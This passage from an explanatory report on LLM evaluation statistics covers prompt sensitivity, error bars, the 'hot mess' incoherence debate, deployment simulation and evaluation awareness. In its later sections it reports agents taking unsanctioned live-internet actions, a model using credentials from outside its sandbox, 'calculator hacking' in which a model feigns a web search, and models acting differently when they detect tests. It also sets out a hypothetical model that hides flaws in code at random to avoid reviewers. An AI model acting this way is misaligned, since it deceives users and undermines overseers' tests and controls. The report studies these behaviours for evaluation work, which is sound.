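An evaluator needs repeated runs of each wording to separate the variation due to wording from the variation between runs. If the evaluator picks a wording at random and runs it $K$ times, the average of those runs has a variance of 0.107 + 0.143/$K$, where 0.107 is the variance due to wording. With one run per wording, this is 0.25, and all of it seems to come from the wording. With ten runs, it is 0.121, much closer to the true 0.107.

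### Typos, layouts and paraphrases

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that small changes to a prompt's layout, such as capitalization, spacing or separators, could greatly change a model's accuracy. Other early studies found similar effects. In one, changing the labels of the answer options from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study by Cao and colleagues in which even strong open models did much worse on their worst wordings, and those wordings were often unpredictable.

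Most of this work used small models, and many researchers expected the problem to fade as models grew. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested this on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models. They altered the questions in existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They introduced typos and spacing errors, padded the prompt with extra characters, added irrelevant context or paraphrased the question. The table shows how many points of accuracy some of the models lost under the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

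| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest models were much less sensitive to padding than the smallest Llama, but typos harmed all of them. Paraphrases did little damage except to GPT-5. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three word-level alterations, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

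The researchers then used the law of total variance to split the variance in each model's results into two terms, with the question as the description. The first term comes from questions that are consistently easy or hard for the model, and the second comes from changes in correctness between versions of the same question. The second term made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

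These shares are upper bounds because the researchers ran each version of a question only once. A model that answered at random, with the same chance of success whatever the wording, would also have given different results across versions. The shares also don't measure the size of the total variance. If a model is right 90% of the time, its total variance is 0.09, and a quarter of that is only about 0.02.

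### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Many studies use simple rules, such as searching the reply for an answer in a fixed format. Others count the option label the model rates most probable as its answer. If the model would have begun its reply with "The correct option is", the label probabilities may be tiny and a poor guide to the answer it would have written.

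Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared rule-based scoring with a language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rule-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models was 0.30 under rule-based scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

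On a mathematics benchmark, rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the judge was not essential. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge raised the open models' rank correlation only from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended considerably on the template.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence supports this for average scores, but less so for individual answers. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions. For the other 27% (48% on GPQA), changing the template changed whether the answer was right at least once. The models always took the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain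 these changes, although rounding may have caused a few.

An average score can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two templates, but 10 of those are right only with the first template and another 10 only with the second. The score is the same even though the results differ on 20 questions. A description that names the model and the benchmark may therefore nearly determine the score but leave many individual answers undetermined.

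Romanou and colleagues asked for a bare answer letter in the multiple-choice tests, so scoring problems may explain some of the losses they found, particularly those from padding. Scoring problems probably don't explain all of the losses, because the typos real users make can change the model's answer as well as its format.

### Error bars for evaluations

A benchmark score varies for two further reasons. The evaluator could have chosen different questions, and the model could have given different answers to the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a very large pool. If $x$ is the model's chance of success on a question, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its result over repeated runs, and the evaluator runs each of $n$ questions $K$ times, then

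$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

The law of total variance applies here too, with the question as the description. Repeating questions reduces only the variance in the average score that comes from differences between runs of the same question, while adding questions also reduces the variance that comes from differences between questions.

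In Miller's example, the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. With 200 questions and one run of each, the standard error of the score is 3.5 percentage points. Four runs of each question reduce it to 2.5 points, but more repeats cannot reduce it below 2.0. Asking 800 different questions once each would take the same 800 runs and give a standard error of 1.8 points.

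An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about similar questions outside the test has to include the variance from question choice. A company that cares only about 200 particular requests can ignore that variance, and can then bring the error as close to zero as it likes by repeating the runs.

Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to make their results less noisy. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature. On a true-or-false test with one-token answers, temperature zero turns a 60% chance of the correct answer into 100% and a 40% chance into 0%. In the 200-question example, this removes all the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error is again 3.5 points, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it. Temperature zero can also shift the expected score, for example from 67% to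 75% if the chances of success are spread evenly between one third and 1.

When the model answers in a single token and the evaluator can see its probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score. This removes the variance from sampling without changing the model's behaviour.

The standard error also needs correcting when questions are related. In DROP, a reading test, many questions concern the same passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may miss several questions at once. Allowing for this made the standard error of one Anthropic model's score about three times as large. Comparing two models question by question can often be more precise than using their separate error bars, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. In Miller's example, if the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, this method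 reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

Miller's formula does not include the effect of the prompt template. When every question uses the same template, adding questions does not reduce the template's effect on the average. In the ARC-Challenge results of Hua and colleagues, the standard deviation across templates was between 0.5 and 2 points for each of the seven models when a judge scored the answers. That is smaller than the 3.5 points in the 200-question example, but the 28 points for Gemma 2 under rigid scoring is far larger.

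### The Hot Mess of AI

Variation between runs may also bear on how advanced AI systems will fail. Many AI safety researchers worry that a highly capable system will consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. It could instead fail in inconsistent ways that serve no goal, a possibility Sohl-Dickstein called the "hot mess" theory in 2023. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They did the work in a research fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sohl-Dickstein is a co-author.

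They divided errors into bias and variance. For squared error, the division is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - f)^2\right] = \left(y - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where $y$ is the correct result and $f$ is the result of one run. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the gap between the correct result and the model's average result. The second is the variance between runs. Statisticians traditionally use this formula to study what happens when they train a model again on different data. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only its runs.

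They define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $q_i$:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Error}(q_i)}$$

Two models can both be wrong 40% of the time but differ in error-incoherence. In this example, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The first model is always wrong on the same 40% of questions and always right on the rest. Its results never vary between runs, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second is wrong on 40% of runs of every question. Its average score on each question is 0.6, so its squared bias is 0.16 and its variance is 0.24. These add up to a total error of 0.40, so its error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6.

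Someone with a record of past runs could predict every result of the first model, but for the second they could do no better than forecast a 60% chance of success each time. The variance term is the best average Brier score available to a predictor who knows how often the model succeeds on each question.

If a model is wrong on a fraction $e$ of runs of every question, the same calculation gives an error-incoherence of $1 - e$. A model that is wrong on 1% of runs of every question therefore scores 0.99. The measure describes the composition of a model's errors, not how many it makes.

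Error-incoherence also depends on how much detail the evaluator records. Suppose a model always misses a four-option question but picks each of the three wrong options equally often. Error-incoherence is 0 if the evaluator records only right or wrong, because the results never vary, but it is 1/3 if the evaluator records the chosen option and calculates squared error across all four options.

### Tasks, models and findings

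Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model must fix problems in real software and automatic tests check its work. They also asked questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they mainly used a version of the formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Squared error gave similar patterns.

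The clearest finding was that error-incoherence was higher for groups of questions that prompted longer reasoning and, on SWE-bench, for tasks on which models took more actions. Because longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question had similar accuracy to the shorter runs but much higher error-incoherence.

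On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest group it stayed the same or rose, although that trend was noisy. All errors became less common as the models grew, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias.

The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger models, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the models in this experiment always took the most probable token, and the variance came from 4,096 different starting points. For a predictor who knew the starting point, the split between bias and variance would have been different.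 The result therefore concerns variation across inputs, not inconsistency between repeated runs.

The paper also reports an informal survey of 15 people, who listed and ranked AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. The more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent another group tended to judge it. This is weak evidence about AI, because the survey measured people's opinions and its question about coherence combined several ideas.

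Averaging several answers to the same question reduced error-incoherence, as statistical theory predicts. With $E$ answers in each average, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and the bias did not change. An agent often can't average over several attempts because it can't undo actions such as sending a payment.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. But they think a model trained on a badly specified goal could pursue it consistently, so mistakes in specifying goals deserve relatively more attention.

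### Does longer reasoning cause inconsistent errors?

The rise in error-incoherence on harder questions needs an explanation other than the higher error rate. If errors are spread evenly over runs, error-incoherence is $1 - e$, where $e$ is the error rate, so it falls as mistakes become more common. One commenter on the online forum LessWrong overlooked this when they called the main finding obvious, reasoning that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance.

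*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long chain can make a plausible case for more of them. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whatever model was answering it. This could explain what the hot mess paper found when it compared runs of the same question, a comparison that is otherwise its best protection against differences in difficulty.

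The paper offers some evidence that longer reasoning does not itself make errors less consistent. When models had a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning in a particular run is probably a sign that the model has not settled on an answer. The distinction hardly matters for prediction, because either way an unusually long run suggests that another run may give a different answer.

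### Does inconsistency show that there is no goal?

The most detailed criticism of the paper's conclusion came from LessWrong user RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He argued that the researchers called a narrow statistical quantity "incoherence" and then drew conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a tiny bias and a somewhat larger variance would have very high error-incoherence, yet it might make almost no errors and pursue its goals very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would have an error-incoherence of zero. RobertM also thought the abstract overemphasized the cases where larger models were less consistent.

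One of the paper's authors accepted part of this in the comments and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract used "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post to describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent and to note that the method can reveal little about hidden or open-ended goals.

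Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He argued that AI companies train models to make fewer errors of every kind, so it is an open question whether the remaining errors will be consistent. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of far more capable systems better than thought experiments do. He also responded to the objection that the paper ignores systems that deliberately deceive their developers. He said such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome.

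That reply holds only if the system brings about the outcome in most runs. Suppose a model follows a rule of hiding a flaw in one program in twenty, chosen at random so that reviewers are less likely to notice. On any one programming task it fails in 5% of runs, so its error-incoherence is 0.95. If an evaluator instead checks whether a batch of 200 programs contains at least one flaw, more than 99.99% of batches do, and the error-incoherence is below 0.0001. The model and its rule are the same in both cases, but an evaluator who looked only at single runs would classify this consistent policy as a hot mess.

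Randomness can also be the best way to achieve a goal. Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that an ideal player of some games has to vary its moves unpredictably, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tests language models on such a game, where the best strategy is as random as possible. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophy paper, gives the example of the Go program AlphaZero, which randomises which moves it explores. This objection is weaker against the results on GPQA, because each question has one right answer and varying the answer gains nothing.

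Variation between runs can also come from a rule that depends on something the evaluator has left out of the description. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten sets of example questions placed in the prompt, with three runs for each set. A model whose answer depended entirely on the examples would have given the same answer in all three runs of a set, but different answers between sets. The published figure counts both kinds of variation as variance. For the safety questions, the researchers repeated the same prompt 30 times, so this problem does not arise there. On one question about being disconnected, which they chose as an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every sample. (A later section deals with unstable answers to questions about a model's values.)

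The paper's argument still has some merit. A third commenter wrote that a capable system with a single wrong objective would normally take whatever action best served that objective, and would have no reason to act differently in the next run. Inconsistent errors are therefore some evidence against such an objective, at least where randomness brings no advantage and the objective would affect most runs. This evidence is weak for systems much more capable than those tested, and weakest for systems that rarely misbehave.

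An evaluator who suspects that a hidden rule explains a model's errors can look for it with the law of total variance. If accounting for some feature of the situation, such as whether the prompt mentions a test, removes most of the variance between runs, then that feature predicts the errors. The evaluator can also examine the content of the errors, because a count of passed and failed tests would miss some patterns, such as rare coding mistakes that all let the same outsider into the system.

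## Estimating how often a behaviour will occur in use

Before releasing a model, a company wants to know how often it will do certain unwanted things once millions of people are using it. As in the example of the ten wordings, the rate measured in a test depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the model. For each input $x$, let $p(x)$ be the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled reply to that input shows the behaviour. If a share $D(x)$ of all inputs are $x$, the rate in that population is

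$$r_D = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

Changing the mix of inputs can reverse which of two models misbehaves more often. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a request designed to provoke misbehaviour. An old model misbehaves in 20% of those conversations and in 0.01% of ordinary ones, or about 30 times per 100,000 conversations overall. A new model misbehaves in 10% of the provocative conversations and 0.03% of the ordinary ones, or about 40 times per 100,000. The new model would misbehave half as often on a test made up entirely of provocative requests, but a third more often in use.

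Similar reversals happen with real models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared the rate of unsafe replies to "challenging prompts" with the rate in ChatGPT after release, for successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The challenging prompts come from real conversations in which a model had misbehaved.

| Change of model | Type of unsafe reply | Challenging prompts | ChatGPT, per 100,000 replies |
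|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Disallowed sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |

In the first two rows, the rates moved in opposite directions. In the third row, failures on the challenging prompts disappeared, while the rate in ChatGPT fell by only 14%. Challenging prompts are still useful for finding out how a model behaves in situations that are rare in ordinary traffic.

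### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved this figure from the underlying rate. One common version, the Wilson interval, includes every rate for which 10 cases would lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number. If the true rate were 4.5%, the expected number would be 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2.3, so 10 would be just at the upper limit. If it were 14.4%, the expected number would be 17.6 with a standard deviation of 3.9, and 10 would be at the lower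 limit. In general, for an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs and $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval from 4.5% to 14.4% assumes independent runs with the same mix of models under the same conditions. The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was affected in 9 of its 43 runs, a rate of 21% with an interval from 11% to 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was affected in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The pooled figure of 8.2% therefore does not estimate the rate for any single model, and it would have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs.

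The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. This makes the interval too narrow. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval would be 3.6% to 17.8%.

Even a correct interval would be a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve it within the intended limits. The agents had no specific instruction against the kind of action they took. The public cannot buy these models in the configurations AISI tested, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The rate in ordinary use is probably much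 lower, but we cannot estimate how much lower from these runs, even by repeating them 10,000 times under the same conditions.

### Replaying past conversations

To estimate a rate in ordinary use, an evaluator needs inputs that resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, takes them from conversations that people have already had with an older model. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

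1. Researchers draw conversations at random from recent use of the older model, after software has removed identifying information. They cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. They discard the older model's reply, and the candidate model (the one awaiting release) writes a new one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels each new reply for each known type of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
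5. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so the forecasts apply to only part of the models' use.

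The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release, they registered a revised set from a more realistic version of the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the revised set. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

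### How accurate the forecasts were

Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of about 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. Some of this error is sampling noise, since a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 appears about ten times in 200,000 replies, give or take three. According to OpenAI, the lowest rate the method can estimate is about one in 200,000 messages. The next section covers methods for rarer behaviours.

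The researchers also checked whether the method predicted the direction of change in the nine content categories that had challenging prompts, over three releases. In 13 cases the rate in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. The gap is partly due to the scoring. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, and the researchers counted a tie as a miss. Nine of the 13 cases came from the retrospective studies. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

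The forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but on the researchers' preregistered statistical score it was no better on average. The researchers point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories in which a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. In the other nine categories, the simulation did better in only three.

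The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as in ChatGPT, but the rates differed widely for the categories with the worst errors, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate the replies caused these differences, and they have since changed it.

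Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit detected it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so the company could have known about it before release. But this is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is limited evidence that the audit would catch others. The two results together suggest that a simulation can reveal a behaviour and still give a poor estimate of its rate.

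### Future users and conversations that take another course

Deployment simulation measures the new model's behaviour in the old model's conversations. If $h$ is a conversation up to the user's latest message, the forecast and the actual rate are

$$\text{forecast} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_{\text{old}}}\left[p_{\text{new}}(h)\right], \qquad \text{actual rate} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_{\text{new}}}\left[p_{\text{new}}(h)\right]$$

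Even with a perfect simulated environment, the estimated rate of a behaviour can differ from its rate in use because the test conversations differ from the real ones. People may ask a new model for different things, especially if it has new abilities or tools. The new model's replies also change what users write next. Suppose a user mentions a conspiracy theory, the old model answers soberly, and the conversation moves to another topic. A new model that encouraged the theory might, by its tenth reply, be in a conversation unlike any in the old records. Replaying the old conversation tests the new model's tenth reply only after nine sober replies from the old model.

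Williams and colleagues measured the combined effect by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies in its own conversations. Because the latter contain GPT-5.4's earlier replies, the comparison captures both new requests and any change of course. They estimate that with a perfect environment the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also mention preliminary experiments in which simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. These results are reassuring for two similar models a few months apart, but the researchers warn against assuming that the same would hold after a large jump in capability.

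The forecasts were less accurate when they were based on much older conversations. One test replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with two early ChatGPT models, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts still correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers without access to private records could therefore make rough forecasts from public data.

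Agent sessions are harder to replay, because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a study of 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model therefore simulated the results of the agent's actions. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to outside services. Another judge might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

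### Signs of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. It matters for forecasts if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a test contains signs that it is a test and the model responds to them, the test differs from ordinary use in a way that affects the outcome. A tester who doesn't account for these signs may wrongly believe that the two situations are the same.

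Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases that look like tests and in 1% of cases that don't. An evaluator who runs 10,000 obvious tests will see about 10 failures and report an interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. If 5% of real conversations look like tests, the rate in use will be 0.96%, more than five times the upper limit.

Williams and colleagues measured three forms of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to classify a record as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

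| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The first column shows that the signs are there for the model to use, and they were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. It does not show that the model uses them, since the model may not consider the matter unless asked. The other two columns come closer to showing whether it does, but they miss anything the model leaves out of its written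 reasoning.

Anthropic has tried to get around this by examining models' internal activity. In the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company scored transcripts from its automated behavioural audits from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help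 Net Security, 2026). The true figures could be higher, because Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The 43% was measured only in the audit scenarios, and it doesn't show how the model's choices changed. A model might behave better in what looks like a test, or worse if it treats the people in the scenario as fictional. AISI's investigators have mixed evidence on whether the agents in their July runs treated the task as fiction. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2. That criticism seems right, because a forecaster who knows only that awareness affected 43% of the transcripts cannot tell whether to raise or lower the measured rate of a behaviour.

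Some indirect evidence comes from a separate set of more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. A difference in awareness probably does not explain the gap, because their awareness scores were almost the same, at 35% and 36%, though these come from other tests. Running the same scenarios with and without the signs of a test would check this directly.

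### Generated scenarios and longer conversations

Evaluators can also have a language model write the test situations, as Anthropic's open-source framework Bloom (December 2025) does to automate tests of a chosen behaviour. Anthropic published results for four behaviours: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage, self-preservation, and bias in the model's own favour. Others can add behaviours, as *Three Behavioral Evals on Claude's Medical Safety* did for medical safety. Petri, a related Anthropic tool, explores how models behave in invented multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the conversations look less like tests.

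Tools that use a model to write test scenarios can produce situations that are missing from past conversations, including ones that would be dangerous in reality. But the failure rate depends on which scenarios the model writes, and nothing ensures that these occur in the same proportions as in real use. If one model fails in 12% of the generated scenarios and another in 6%, the first is worse on that set, but neither figure can be used to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

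Generated conversations can also include back-and-forth, which is missing when earlier messages are replayed unchanged. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers how to measure a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm and, according to Business Standard, recommends having one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. Its example is a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless on its own, so a test of single messages could miss the scam.

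The evidence supports testing whole conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, but these rates did not reliably predict how the models behaved in later turns. Behaviour can also improve during a conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which models became more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide after the user had disclosed it several times. Results can vary by topic too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn tests, the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

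Anthropic's method counts a conversation as failed if any reply in it is inappropriate, while deployment simulation counts single replies, so their rates are not comparable. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, 18% of 20-reply conversations would fail. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the share. A forecast therefore has to specify whether it counts replies, conversations or users.

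The remaining weakness is the simulated user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulated users the same objectives in every conversation but lets them adapt their messages to each model. They write briefly, disclose things gradually and make typing errors, and five experts rated their realism. Even realistic messages can occur at unrealistic rates, for example if simulated users persist after a refusal more often than real people do. In separate guidance, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and recommends checking them against real usage where possible. For a rate forecast, that check would have to cover how often people start each kind of conversation and how long they continue it.

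## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in tests

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times and never sees a certain behaviour, such as answering a plain factual question in verse. The behaviour may be impossible, or it may only be rare. If it has the same probability $p$ in every run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% standard, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

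$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 runs in which the behaviour never appears, the upper bound on its rate is 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 cases in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million such runs. The bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Deployment simulation cannot measure behaviours this rare either.

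A count of clean runs doesn't show how likely each input was to produce the behaviour. An input that produced one harmless reply might have had a 20% chance of producing the behaviour, or a chance of one in a billion. Several methods can estimate rates below the 3/n bound by measuring how close each input came to producing it.

### Three measures of risk

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, mostly at Anthropic) proposed measuring each test query's elicitation probability (the chance that it produces the behaviour in question) and using the highest values to forecast what will happen with many more queries.

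An evaluator can estimate an elicitation probability by sampling many replies to the same query and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the evaluator can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. This requires only a single pass through the model, so it takes much less compute than sampling, and it works even when the probability is one in a trillion.

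Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of $n$ queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once, or $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$.

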